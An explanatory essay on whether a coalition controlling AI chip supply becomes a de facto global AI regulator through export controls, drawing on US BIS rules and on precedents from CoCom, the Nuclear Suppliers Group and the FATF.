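# AI standards set through export controls: does a coalition of liberal states become a global regulator in practice?

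## What are export controls, and how do they reach AI in other countries?

An export control is a law that forbids sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence, which often carries conditions. Most international agreements on export controls cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that deliver them. Since October 2022, the United States has also used export controls to limit who can buy the chips that train and run advanced AI. The Netherlands and Japan also require licences to export machines that make such chips.

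A small group of states, here called the coalition, holds nearly all of this supply. States outside it are non-members. A non-member that wants chips, cloud computing or models may have to accept an access condition, which is something a foreign state or firm must do to get or keep them. A rule written in Washington can therefore change how a company runs a data centre in Malaysia, even though Malaysians had no part in writing it. If enough of these conditions accumulate, the coalition may become a de facto regulator of AI, meaning that its rules govern others in practice although no law gives it authority over them.

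### Who grants licences, and what triggers them

Every state licenses its own exports. In the United States, three departments share this work, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles civilian goods with military uses, including advanced chips. The State Department licenses arms, and the Treasury runs financial sanctions. The European Union cannot order its members to control chip technology, but its export regulation lets each member control goods that are not on the EU's control list for reasons of public security. The Dutch government used that power in June 2023 to require licences for chipmaking equipment. Japan announced licence requirements for 23 types of equipment the same year, under a 1949 trade act.

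Whether a shipment needs a US licence depends on the item, its destination, the buyer and the use, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)* (2015) covers in that order.

Exporters first classify the item. The Commerce Control List gives each controlled product a code, such as 3A090 for powerful AI chips. Goods under US jurisdiction but not on the list, mostly ordinary commercial products, fall into a residual class. Exporters then check a chart that matches the reason for controlling the item against the destination country, so the same chip can ordinarily go to Germany without a licence but needs one for China.

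Controls on buyers apply to named companies and institutions. Most shipments to those on the Entity List, such as Huawei, need a licence even when the goods are not on the control list. Controls on uses depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. Older ones concerned weapons of mass destruction, and in October 2022 BIS added the production of advanced chips in China. CSIS also describes controls on services, under which an American engineer needs a licence to help a Chinese factory make advanced chips, even if no controlled product is transferred.

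A licence requirement still allows exports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves. BIS may review applications with a presumption of denial or case by case. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, under conditions set out in the Federal Register text. For example, the buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume that goes to customers in the United States.

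The US government has expanded these controls as it closed gaps in them. After the first restrictions of October 2022, American designers such as Nvidia sold Chinese customers slightly slower chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered these nearly as good for training AI, and in October 2023 it widened the controls to catch more of them. In December 2024, BIS added more chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up worldwide licensing, but the government never enforced it. BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026 with a rule that also restricts renting computing power to Chinese companies.

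### The supply chain and its chokepoints

Governments concentrate on chips because the other ingredients of AI are hard to withhold. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that people can easily share data, algorithms and trained models, while chips are physical objects that sellers can refuse to deliver and officials can count. Large-scale training is also difficult to hide because it takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Few firms can make the chips, so chipmaking is a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain held by so few firms or states that they can cut others off.

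| Stage | What it supplies | Where the supply sits |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Circuit plans, and the software for drawing them | United States, with Nvidia the leading AI chip designer |
| Chipmaking machines | Lithography tools, which print circuits on silicon, and other equipment | Netherlands for the most advanced lithography; Japan and the United States for much of the rest |
| Fabrication | Finished processors | Taiwan, where TSMC makes most leading AI chips |
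| Memory | High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, with a smaller American share |
| Cloud computing | Remote use of chips, for rent | Mainly US companies, with data centres in many countries |
| Model weights | The numbers that make up a trained model | US companies for the strongest closed models; Chinese companies for many strong open ones |

The supply chain is narrowest at lithography. According to CSIS, the Dutch company ASML is the sole supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to make cutting-edge AI chips, so a buyer refused by the Dutch government has no other supplier. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, adds Germany and the United Kingdom to the states in the table and finds that together these allies have an advantage at nearly every step of the chain. No single country has the whole chain, since the United States designs the chips but depends on Taiwan to make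 them, and Taiwan depends on Dutch machines.

Export controls are less effective towards the bottom of the table. Data centres are far more widespread than chip factories, and a company can copy model weights in minutes. US export law also excludes published information and software, so it largely does not cover openly released weights. The AI Diffusion Rule had created a list entry for the weights of certain closed models. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the November 2026 rule deleted that entry. Controls on particular buyers and uses can still apply to these weights because they do not depend on a list entry.

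### Measuring a chip

A control on powerful chips needs a definition of power. The US measure is total processing performance, or TPP, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is the basic arithmetic of a neural network. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the multiplication and the addition count separately. Bit length is the number of bits in each number being multiplied.

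Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's specifications list 989 trillion operations because they count each multiplication and addition separately. The chip's total processing performance (TPP) is therefore 2 × 494.5 × 16, or about 15,800. The H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the bit length halves, so the TPP stays the same and a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting a different number format.

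The main threshold in the 2023 rule is a TPP of 4,800. The H100's TPP is more than three times that, while its predecessor, the A100, barely exceeds the threshold at 4,992. TPP measures only arithmetic and leaves out memory speed, which matters a good deal for running a finished model.

### One chip, several governments

Suppose a company in California designs an AI chip with a TPP above the threshold. A factory in Taiwan makes it, a Malaysian operator installs it in a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, and a firm in a third country rents it.

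The first border crossing happens when the designer sends its plans to Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, which sets the reach of the US rules, treats sending technology abroad as an export like any other. The US government can refuse this export if the plans belong to a class that needs a licence for Taiwan. The Dutch and Japanese governments had their chance to refuse earlier, when the factory bought its machines.

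The finished chip then leaves Taiwan for Malaysia. Taiwan's government can stop the shipment under Taiwanese law. American law offers three possible grounds for the US government to stop it too, even though the chip has never been in the United States.

One basis for US export control is a product's origin. Goods made in the United States stay under US export law wherever they go and, according to Bureau of Industry and Security guidance, however many times they are resold. A chip made in a Taiwanese factory is not covered on this basis.

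A foreign product can also fall under US law because of its American content. Under the de minimis rule, this happens when controlled US parts or software make up more than 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent for a few embargoed destinations such as Iran. Only content that would itself need a licence for the final destination counts. A German machine worth $100,000 comes under US law if it contains $30,000 of such parts, but with $20,000 it does so only if it is going to one of those embargoed destinations. For some chipmaking equipment there is no minimum, and a single American chip inside can be enough. Under Bureau of Industry and Security instructions, the calculation excludes technology used to design or produce the foreign product, so a chip designed entirely in California but made in Taiwan can have no American content in this sense.

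The foreign direct product rule closes that gap by extending US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. The version for AI chips has a product test and a destination test. A chip meets the product test if it is on the control list and is either the direct product of specified US technology or software, or made in a plant with essential equipment that is itself such a product. The Californian chip meets this test through its design, and very probably through the factory's equipment too. The destination test now covers any location worldwide. The much narrower version in force in November 2024, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024), covered listed groups of countries, plus companies with headquarters in China or other arms-embargoed states. Malaysia was not in those groups, so the rule would not have covered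 the sale of this chip to a Malaysian-owned operator.

Not every shipment that comes under US law needs a licence, but one to Malaysia now does. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced the requirement for Malaysia and four other countries, with an exclusion for companies headquartered in the US. The Taiwanese and US governments can therefore both block the shipment. US law classes it as a re-export, which means sending a controlled item from one foreign country to another. The rules apply according to the final destination, so a stop in Dubai on the way makes no difference.

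Once the chips arrive, Malaysia can apply its own law on imports and data centres. Neither Malaysian approval nor the American licence replaces the other, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rules expressly leave foreign legal duties in place. In this case the two governments do not seem to be in conflict. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported the Malaysian position two days after BIS released the rule.

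US law continues to apply to the chip after it is installed. Selling it to a company in Thailand would be another re-export. Selling it to another buyer in Kuala Lumpur, or putting it to a different use, would be a transfer within a country, and the US government may require a licence for this too, even though the chip has not crossed a border.

US export controls long did not cover renting chips remotely. In 2009 and again in 2014, BIS took the view that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy. Whether the United States can block a rental now depends on the tenant. It ordinarily cannot if the tenant is an Indian company, though Malaysia could forbid the rental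 and India could forbid its own firm to take part. If the tenant or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, the operator needs a US licence once such access exceeds 12,000,000 TPP in total, or about 760 H100s. The rule still works by controlling the hardware, because a change to this kind of use counts as a new transfer of the chips, as Morrison Foerster explains.

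A Malaysian operator that ignores these controls risks civil penalties and loss of the right to receive US exports, according to Bureau of Industry and Security guidance. Losing US exports is the stronger threat to a business that must keep buying chips, and the US can impose it without the help of a Malaysian court. Lawyers disagree about whether international law permits the US to apply its controls abroad in this way.

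### Security standards and safety standards

Access conditions can serve security or safety. A security standard protects chips or model weights from theft, forbidden customers, or diversion, which means passing controlled items to an unlicensed buyer or use. A safety standard governs how developers build, test or release AI models, to prevent harm from the models themselves. The customer checks in the January 2026 licence policy are a security standard because they determine who may log in to the chips but do not limit what an approved customer's model can do. A requirement to test, before release, whether a model helps people make biological weapons would be a safety standard.

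Writers on export controls often conflate security with safety. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a trade-law firm's summary of the AI Diffusion Rule, describes access for those who accept "certain safety and security mitigations". CSET goes further and argues that by controlling chip production the allies can ensure that AI is developed and used "safely and ethically". That argument needs another step, because keeping chips away from a Chinese military laboratory does not make a licensed buyer in Malaysia test its models.

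Sastry and colleagues suggest that the missing step might be a rule such as requiring cloud providers to report large training runs, or requiring several parties to approve a risky one. In 2024 they judged that some such ideas were already in trials and that others still needed basic research.

A requirement to protect model weights is harder to classify, because a thief might use a stolen model to do serious harm. It is still a security standard, since it requires the developer to guard the weights but not to change the model's behaviour.

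## When does influence over another country count as regulating it?

Calling a coalition a global regulator of AI implies that people abroad build or use AI differently because the coalition set a rule and can enforce it. Most influence between countries is not regulation in this sense, but everyday usage does not separate the two. *The United States Regulates Artificial Intelligence with Export Controls* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) treats the AI Diffusion Rule as regulation of AI because it limited where American companies could send chips and models. By that usage, any embargo regulates the country it targets, even if nothing that country does could restore the supply.

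### A definition and five tests

Textbooks define regulation in several ways. In the narrowest definition, a government issues rules and a specialist agency monitors and enforces them. A wider one includes any direct state intervention in the economy, such as a tax or a subsidy. The widest covers everything that shapes behaviour, whether or not anyone intended it to. None of these suits relations between states very well. Read strictly, the narrowest rules out regulating another country, because no American agency has general authority over what happens in Malaysia. The wider one would count every embargo as regulation, and the widest would count even the price of electricity as regulation of data centres.

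Julia Black, a British legal scholar, proposed a middle course that many writers on regulation now follow. She defines regulation as a "sustained and focused attempt to alter the behaviour of others", guided by set standards or aims and meant to bring about a result that the regulator has identified at least in outline. The regulator may set standards, gather information and use some means of changing behaviour. Under this definition, the regulator need not be a state or have legal authority over those it regulates, so a government can be the target. John Braithwaite and Peter Drahos, who study global business regulation, argue that Moody's and Standard & Poor's regulate the governments that issue bonds through their credit ratings.

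Five tests make this definition usable for relations between states:

- **General standard.** The demand covers a class of countries or firms, outlasts a single deal, and is definite enough for an outsider to know whether it complies.
- **Intention.** Whoever makes the demand wants outsiders to act differently.
- **Monitoring.** Someone finds out whether they do.
- **Penalty.** A breach costs the outsider something, which may be a fine or the loss of access to goods or markets.
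- **Change in conduct.** Outsiders do things that they would not otherwise have done.

Black says that regulation may involve information-gathering and behaviour-modification, but does not require either. Requiring monitoring and penalties is stricter, but without them it is hard to tell a rule from an appeal. In 2024, for example, the UN General Assembly called on all countries to make AI systems safe and trustworthy, but nobody inspects or punishes countries that do not.

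The test of actual change departs from Black, who deliberately leaves out effectiveness. A speed limit that every driver ignores is still regulation. But a de facto regulator is by definition one whose rules govern in practice, so effect matters here. It is also the hardest thing to establish, because one has to estimate what a country would have done anyway and check whether the laws it passes are enforced.

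Foreign rules can change what a country's companies do, with or without changing the country's laws. A Malaysian data-centre operator that screens its tenants to keep a US licence has changed its conduct, but Malaysian law has not changed. If Malaysia wrote the same screening into its own law, the duty would also bind operators that never buy an American chip.

### Denial, bargains, markets and networks

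Refusing to sell to a country whatever it does fails one of the first tests for regulation. During the Cold War, Western governments refused to sell the Soviet Union advanced computers and machine tools, mainly to keep its armed forces weaker. The Soviet Union could not have restored the supply by adopting an inspection scheme or factory rule. Sanctions that end when a government meets stated terms are closer to regulation, though they usually concern one country and one dispute.

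In an ordinary bargain, two governments trade things each wants, on terms that apply only to them. A supplier might offer a country a reactor in return for a military base. The deal changes the buyer's conduct, and the supplier may well check on it and retaliate for a breach, but the next buyer will face different terms. Bargaining becomes harder to distinguish from regulation once a supplier makes the same offer to everyone and stops negotiating over it.

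The "Brussels Effect" is a harder case because it can change conduct around the world without anyone telling a foreign government what to do. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, introduced the term in 2012 for the way companies apply European Union rules outside Europe. A manufacturer must meet EU standards to sell in the EU, and if running two production lines costs more than making everything to the stricter standard, it makes one version and sells it everywhere. Bradford finds that this depends on a large market, officials able to enforce the rules, and strict standards. The rules must also concern something that cannot easily move elsewhere, such as consumers, and the company must find it impractical to split its product or operations by region. Companies that already comply may then lobby their own governments to write the EU standard into national law, so that it binds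 local competitors too.

Within the EU, its product standards are ordinary regulation. They may also considerably change what a Brazilian factory makes for Brazilians, but no EU inspector checks those goods, and the factory faces no penalty if it goes back to a cheaper version for its home market. The company follows the EU standard at home because running one product line is cheaper than running two. The EU may welcome this, but it would happen even if no one in Brussels intended it.

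Some EU rules do more than this. The European Commission lets companies send personal data freely to a foreign country only if it judges that country's data protection essentially equivalent to the EU's, and it can later withdraw its approval. Japan adopted supplementary rules for data from Europe before it was approved in 2019. The EU sets a general standard for foreign countries, reviews whether they meet it, and can close a channel that their companies use. This passes the tests, unlike the one-product-line mechanism, although people often call both the Brussels Effect. The Regulatory Review reports that scholars suggest the EU's AI law may become a global benchmark, which could refer to either mechanism.

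In 2019, Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described another form of power, "weaponized interdependence". International networks tend to run through a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining where the others already are. Most international bank transfers, for instance, rely on messages sent through SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium. A state with legal power over a hub, and the institutions to use that power, can watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. The US Treasury did this when it obtained SWIFT records after the attacks of September 2001. Such a state can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect, as happened when SWIFT disconnected sanctioned Iranian banks in 2012.

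These powers give a state two of the things a regulator needs, monitoring and a penalty. But a state can also use them to spy through the hub or to cut a rival off for good, and neither use involves a standard that the target could meet. A state that controls a hub is regulating only if others must meet a standard to stay connected.

### CoCom and the neutral states

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) was the Western embargo committee of the Cold War. The United States and most European members of NATO set it up at meetings in Paris in November 1949 and January 1950, and it lasted until 1994. It had no founding treaty and at first no official name. Members agreed unanimously on lists of goods to keep from communist countries, and each member applied them through its own export licences.

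CoCom used export controls to deny technology to the Soviet bloc, but it also wanted Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and Finland, which stayed out of the committee, to adopt parallel controls. One reason was that these neutral countries could buy Western technology and resell it, or make similar goods themselves. In the early 1950s Czechoslovakia tried to obtain through Switzerland and Sweden what CoCom members would no longer sell it (Jensen-Eriksen 2019, *No room for neutrality?*). Another reason was that CoCom's European members were reluctant to give up sales that neutral competitors would take over.

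Sweden gave way to US pressure in steps. In October 1950 it agreed to prevent re-exports of Western strategic goods to the Soviet Union. The US government also wanted Sweden to limit exports of Swedish-made goods, and it restricted and delayed sales of strategic materials to Sweden to press for this. In June 1951 the US ambassador and a senior Swedish official reached an unofficial understanding that Sweden would avoid such exports where possible. Swedish companies then needed their government's approval before selling anything on the CoCom lists to communist buyers. If the government refused, it told the companies to hide the reason and claim they lacked capacity or raw materials. The ball-bearing maker SKF, which had come under direct US pressure, restricted its trade with the Eastern bloc more than its competitors in CoCom countries did.

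Switzerland first promised to keep its strategic exports to Eastern Europe at their 1949–1950 level. Britain and France were satisfied, but the United States was not and blocked many Swiss purchases until Switzerland accepted the Hotz-Linder agreement in July 1951. This oral gentlemen's agreement limited exports of many strategic goods to an "essential" level. In Austria and Finland, American screening committees monitored US shipments with quiet help from local officials. The Finns helped prevent re-exports but refused to stop selling the Soviet Union strategic goods made in Finland, such as tankers and copper.

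The neutral countries changed their conduct, but unevenly. During the Korean War they still supplied about half of non-communist countries' exports to socialist countries in Europe, and at the end of the decade their share was close to 40 per cent. Some of the restraint would have happened without American pressure. Swiss trade with the Soviet Union had been falling since 1949, and in 1952 Swiss exporters did not even fill the quotas that the agreement left them. Many officials and businessmen in neutral countries were anti-communist and did not want to arm the Soviet Union. Jensen-Eriksen accepts all this but still concludes that none of these countries could resist the US demands. That seems right for re-exports, because the Americans could refuse the next shipment.

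The settlements of 1951 look more like bargains than regulation. The United States negotiated with each country separately and in secret, and each got different terms. But staying out of CoCom did not give the neutrals much freedom. Denmark, a member, could oppose American proposals inside the committee and join other small members to block them, while Sweden had no vote and had to keep proving to the United States that it was trustworthy.

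A more general rule came in the 1980s. According to the US National Academies, CoCom members had by then called for national controls of "equal effectiveness", including measures against re-export from third countries. Jensen-Eriksen's *The Northern Front in the Technological Cold War* (2019) traces the Reagan administration's heavy pressure on neutral countries through Finnish archives. In 1984 US officials warned Austria that without tighter re-export controls it would have only "pastries and 1950s machinery". The same year Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, held up a sale of night sights to the Finnish army because of Finland's high-technology re-exports. He wanted Finland to copy Sweden, where a defence agency vetted companies' applications before US officials would look at them. Finland did not go that far, but it tightened its customs rules on goods in transit and added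 military electronics to its list of controlled arms exports.

In 1985 the US Congress put the terms into law. Under section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act, a country outside CoCom could receive the same treatment as a member if it introduced comparable restrictions on trade with communist countries. Its companies would then get American technology quickly, without an individual licence for each purchase. Diplomats called this "Gold Card" status, and countries without it had to compete for the same technology with neighbours that had it.

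This was much closer to regulation than the understandings of 1951. The offer was in a public statute, and the benefit to a government depended on the controls it adopted. The standard was still loose, because American negotiators decided what counted as comparable. But they wanted it to apply generally. They pressed Finland for controls even though they repeatedly told the Finns that no substantial leaks of classified technology had passed through Finland in the mid-1980s. Perle explained that American and European companies would not accept restrictions if the Soviet bloc could switch its orders to countries outside CoCom.

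### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and India

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device that used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters of nuclear technology responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members and decides by consensus. Each member carries out the group's guidelines, which are not a treaty, through its own export licences, much as CoCom's members did. Unlike CoCom, the group publishes its guidelines.

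At first, suppliers required international inspection only of the items they sold and of material produced with them. A country could therefore accept inspection of an imported reactor while running a weapons programme with its own equipment. In 1992 the group closed this gap by making comprehensive safeguards a condition of supply. Under these safeguards, a state declares all its nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify that none of it goes to weapons. The condition covers reactors, fuel and other items made especially for nuclear use, and applies to every buyer except the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons.

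This is a clearer case of rule-making than anything CoCom had for neutral states. The rule is general and public, and it covers what a buying state does throughout its territory, including in plants it built itself. Inspectors from a separate international body check compliance. A state that refuses loses access to most reactor builders and much of the world's uranium.

It is less clear that the suppliers' rule changed any country's conduct. Most countries had already promised comprehensive safeguards by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the condition mattered mainly to the few outside it. India, Pakistan and Israel, which had the strongest reasons to refuse, did so. South Africa joined the treaty in 1991, and Argentina and Brazil agreed to comprehensive safeguards that December, some months before the suppliers adopted their condition. Individual suppliers may have influenced Argentina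 and Brazil, since Germany, which had sold reactors to both, had announced in 1990 that it would require such safeguards for new contracts. But the end of military rule and of the rivalry between the two countries probably mattered more.

The penalty also had gaps. The 1992 condition did not apply to existing contracts, and Russia relied on a 1988 agreement to build two large reactors in India. In 2001 it sent fuel to India's Tarapur plant under an exception for safety emergencies, over the objections of most other members. China joined the group in 2004 and kept building reactors in Pakistan, arguing that an earlier agreement covered them.

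The suppliers' restrictions still hurt India, which had little uranium of its own. By 2007 a fuel shortage was forcing its reactors to run far below capacity. The United States, which wanted India as a strategic partner, agreed in 2005 to seek an exemption for it, and in September 2008 the suppliers waived the comprehensive-safeguards condition for India alone. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to give way. India promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones and to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under IAEA inspection, eight more than were already due to be inspected. It also promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and to follow the group's export guidelines, but it kept its weapons and did not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

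The exemption gave inspectors access to reactors that had been closed to them, and its supporters could fairly say that this was more than 16 years of refusal had achieved. But India negotiated the exemption on terms written for it alone, and Pakistan sought similar treatment and did not get it. After 2008, a government outside the treaty could reasonably conclude that whether the condition applied to it depended partly on how much the leading supplier wanted its friendship. The exemption turned a general standard back into something like a bargain, at least for a buyer as large as India.

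### The Financial Action Task Force and its lists

The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, the disguising of criminal proceeds as legitimate income, and it took on terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001. It has about 40 members, including most large economies. It controls no goods, and its 40 Recommendations are not legally binding, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to them, most through regional bodies rather than as members who write the rules. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) borrows from this model in proposing a body that would certify countries' oversight of AI.

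The FATF's monitoring is unusually thorough. About once a decade, a team of experts reviews a country's laws, visits it, and rates both the laws and how well they work. A country with enough failing ratings becomes eligible for listing, but it has some time to improve before the FATF names it publicly. The list usually called the grey list covers countries that have promised to fix their deficiencies and are under increased monitoring (Inter-American Development Bank, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*). Another list covers high-risk countries, and the FATF asks its members to take countermeasures against the worst of these. In the decade after the present system began in February 2010, it did so only against Iran and North Korea.

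For other countries, being listed carries no official sanction. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that banks penalize them instead. National regulators require banks to examine risky customers more closely and fine them heavily if they fail, but the rules don't specify which customers are risky, so banks use the FATF's list to decide. Payments to a listed country become slower and more expensive, and some banks stop doing business there. Local banks then press their government to adopt the laws that will get the country off the list. In the Philippines, remittance companies joined in because they were losing business.

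Morse tested this on laws that make it a crime to finance terrorism. Fewer than ten countries had any such law in 2001, and only about 20 had a strong one in 2009. Some six years later more than 100 did. To see whether the list had caused this, Morse measured how long countries took to adopt a strong law and compared those that the FATF had listed with those that it had not. Presenting the results at the UCLA Burkle Center, Morse reported these figures:

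| | Listed countries | Unlisted countries |
|---|---|---|
| Had a strong law in 2009 | 0% | About 20% |
| Adopted one within 60 months | Almost 100% | About 25% |

Morse estimated that countries listed by the FATF were eight times more likely to adopt a strong law. Countries for which cross-border banking mattered most moved fastest, as one would expect if listing worked through banks. Germany and Brazil, which the FATF did not list, took longer than many poorer countries that were listed.

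The FATF listed the countries with the weakest systems, which had the most room to improve, and gave each a list of specific defects to repair. Some of the effect may come from that attention. But unlisted countries without a strong law also had room to improve, and most of them did nothing for five years. The gap between listed and unlisted countries is so wide that listing very probably caused a large part of it.

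It is more doubtful that banks were the reason. Morse had found that listing reduced international bank lending to a country by about 14 per cent. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) questioned the banking explanation in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, and re-analysed the estimate in detail in the version they later published. The original estimate rested on 656 quarterly observations from only ten countries, because of gaps in the data on inflation, debt and other controls. Dropping those controls barely changed the estimate in the same sample, so Case-Ruchala and Nance could omit them and include many more countries. With 2,680 observations from 47 listed and 88 unlisted countries, the estimated fall in lending was about 2 per cent and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Listing did not reduce foreign direct investment, portfolio inflows or World Bank aid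 either.

Banks may have better information than the FATF's list gives them, because they consult dozens of other lists and buy profiles of individual customers from screening companies. On this view, governments comply because they expect a financial punishment that mostly does not come. But data on payment messages between banks show that countries added to a grey list received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad, which is some evidence against so strong a conclusion. Both findings could be true if banks delay or refuse many small transfers while large loans continue. That would hurt migrants' families and small exporters without much effect on the totals.

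The dispute matters less to the question of regulation than it may seem, because a penalty can change conduct if governments believe it will hurt them, and officials plainly believed this one would. The dispute does make the FATF's power look more fragile, since a government that learned that listing did little harm might stop complying. Members can threaten one another more directly. When Turkey, a member, was slow to change its laws, the FATF threatened to suspend it.

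Laws have also changed much more than practice. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, notes that 96 per cent of states are compliant or largely compliant with the requirement to make money laundering a crime. Yet field experiments and leaks such as the Panama Papers have shown that banks often fail to check their customers as the law requires, and wealthy countries have been among the worst. Terrorist attacks tend to decline after a country adopts a comprehensive law, but Morse points out that governments may pass such laws when they are already taking other measures against terrorism. So the FATF has changed laws around the world, but its effect on crime remains uncertain.

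### What made the influence regulatory

| Test | CoCom and the neutrals | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Financial Action Task Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| General standard | Weak in 1951, stronger after 1985 | Yes, until India's exemption weakened it | Yes |
| Intention | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring | Yes, by US and local officials | Yes, by IAEA inspectors | Yes, by expert reviews |
| Penalty | Yes, delayed or refused US goods | Yes, with gaps | Yes, but its size is in dispute |
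| Change in conduct | Large for re-exports, smaller for the neutrals' own goods | Little that the rule clearly caused | Large in law, uncertain in practice |

None of these bodies had legal authority over outsiders, so their influence counted as regulation mainly when an outsider could earn access through its conduct. Finland could earn access and rewrote its customs rules, while the embargo never governed how Soviet factories worked because nothing the Soviet Union did would have earned it access. A supplier therefore regulates mainly the countries it is willing to sell to, and the rival that prompted the controls may be the country whose conduct they govern least.

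Countries in the same position also had to face similar terms. Perle pressed Finland despite finding no serious leaks there, because a single exception would have weakened other countries' reason to comply. The nuclear suppliers made such an exception for India. A rule can survive one exception, but each one gives the next country a reason to negotiate instead of complying, and large countries will usually negotiate better than small ones.

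A large penalty was not enough to secure compliance. India went without most foreign nuclear supply for decades because it valued its weapons more, while dozens of governments passed new laws to avoid a listing that may have done them little harm. The difference is partly due to what the rules required. The conditions that changed the most conduct were ones governments could meet without abandoning a central aim. A law against terrorist financing is easy to pass and has few open opponents, and Sweden could restrict some exports without publicly giving up its neutrality.

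Foreign regulators also had supporters inside the countries they sought to influence. Banks in listed countries lobbied for new laws, and Finnish exporters wanted American components more than they wanted to resell them. Companies that depend on foreign supply leave the regulator with much less to do, because they comply themselves and ask their government to make their competitors comply.

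## What would a coalition ask of countries outside it?

Several researchers and one AI executive have proposed ways for the states that control the AI supply chain to set rules for other countries. Under most of the proposals, a country that regulates AI to an agreed standard gets chips, models or access to markets in return. The proposals differ on who writes the standard, how much of a country's conduct it covers, and what happens to governments that refuse it. No government has put any of them into force.

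### Certifying countries

In 2023, Trager and colleagues developed the idea in detail, proposing an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Each country would have its own regulator for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The regulator would license developers, and the law would make developers liable for harm. The international body would audit each country's oversight against a minimum standard. The scheme covers only civilian AI, not systems that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

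Participating states would enforce the certificate by banning imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, and they could also refuse to export chips to those countries. Civil aviation already works in much the same way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but it leaves punishment to national governments. The US Federal Aviation Administration can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if the country falls short, and China and the European Union have related rules. A government that wants its airlines to fly to the largest markets therefore has to satisfy the auditors.

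Trade bans tend to weaken as individual states find it profitable to go on trading. Trager and colleagues suggest that, after some lead time, a country should have to write the bans into its own law to stay certified. This would make enforcement the default, so governments would have to act together to avoid it. The rule also makes joining more demanding, because a country that signs up to get chips may have to stop buying from an uncertified neighbour.

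The import ban is the weakest part of the plan, because it depends on customs officials being able to tell which AI went into a product. Nobody can inspect an accounting program and see which model helped to write it. Trager and colleagues compare the problem to certified timber, which looks like any other timber and so needs a paper trail from forest to shop. They point out that techniques exist for marking digital goods too. Marks might work for a model that a company sells under its own name, but they seem much less likely to work for the ordinary software that companies now write with AI's help, which is a far larger category than it was in 2023.

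Trager and colleagues leave the content of the standard to be negotiated once enough governments agree on the risks. If broad agreement is slow, they would let a smaller group start and then expand. This would be quicker, but countries that joined later would find the standard already written. Partly for this reason, they want the governing board to include states without frontier developers, along with technical experts and civil society. They accept that powerful states may stay out unless they get extra influence, perhaps through weighted voting or permanent seats. The IAEA's board, for example, reserves seats for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology.

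*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Haydn Belfield, 2024) keeps certification but drops the import ban and relies on chip export controls alone. Its proposed Secure Chips Agreement copies the Non-Proliferation Treaty's rule against supplying nuclear material to states without IAEA safeguards. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a country unless an International AI Agency had found its regulation compliant. The agency would monitor individual companies and data centres, much as nuclear inspectors visit individual plants, whereas the body Trager and colleagues propose would mainly audit governments. Ordinary electronics would be unaffected, since these advanced chips are only about one in 400,000 chips.

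Belfield proposes building the agreement in four stages. The first is a registry of advanced chips, to which as few as six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would report sales. In the second, auditors would check at random that chips are where the registry places them, and the last recorded holder would be responsible for any missing ones. In the third, new chips would carry hardware that confirms their location or stops them working unless they regularly receive outside approval. In the fourth, members would refuse chips to countries without approved AI regulation. The agreement would therefore impose only security standards until the last stage, which would add a safety standard. Belfield expects the threat of refusal to last because AI chips go out of date within a few years, so a country cannot stockpile enough of them to ignore it.

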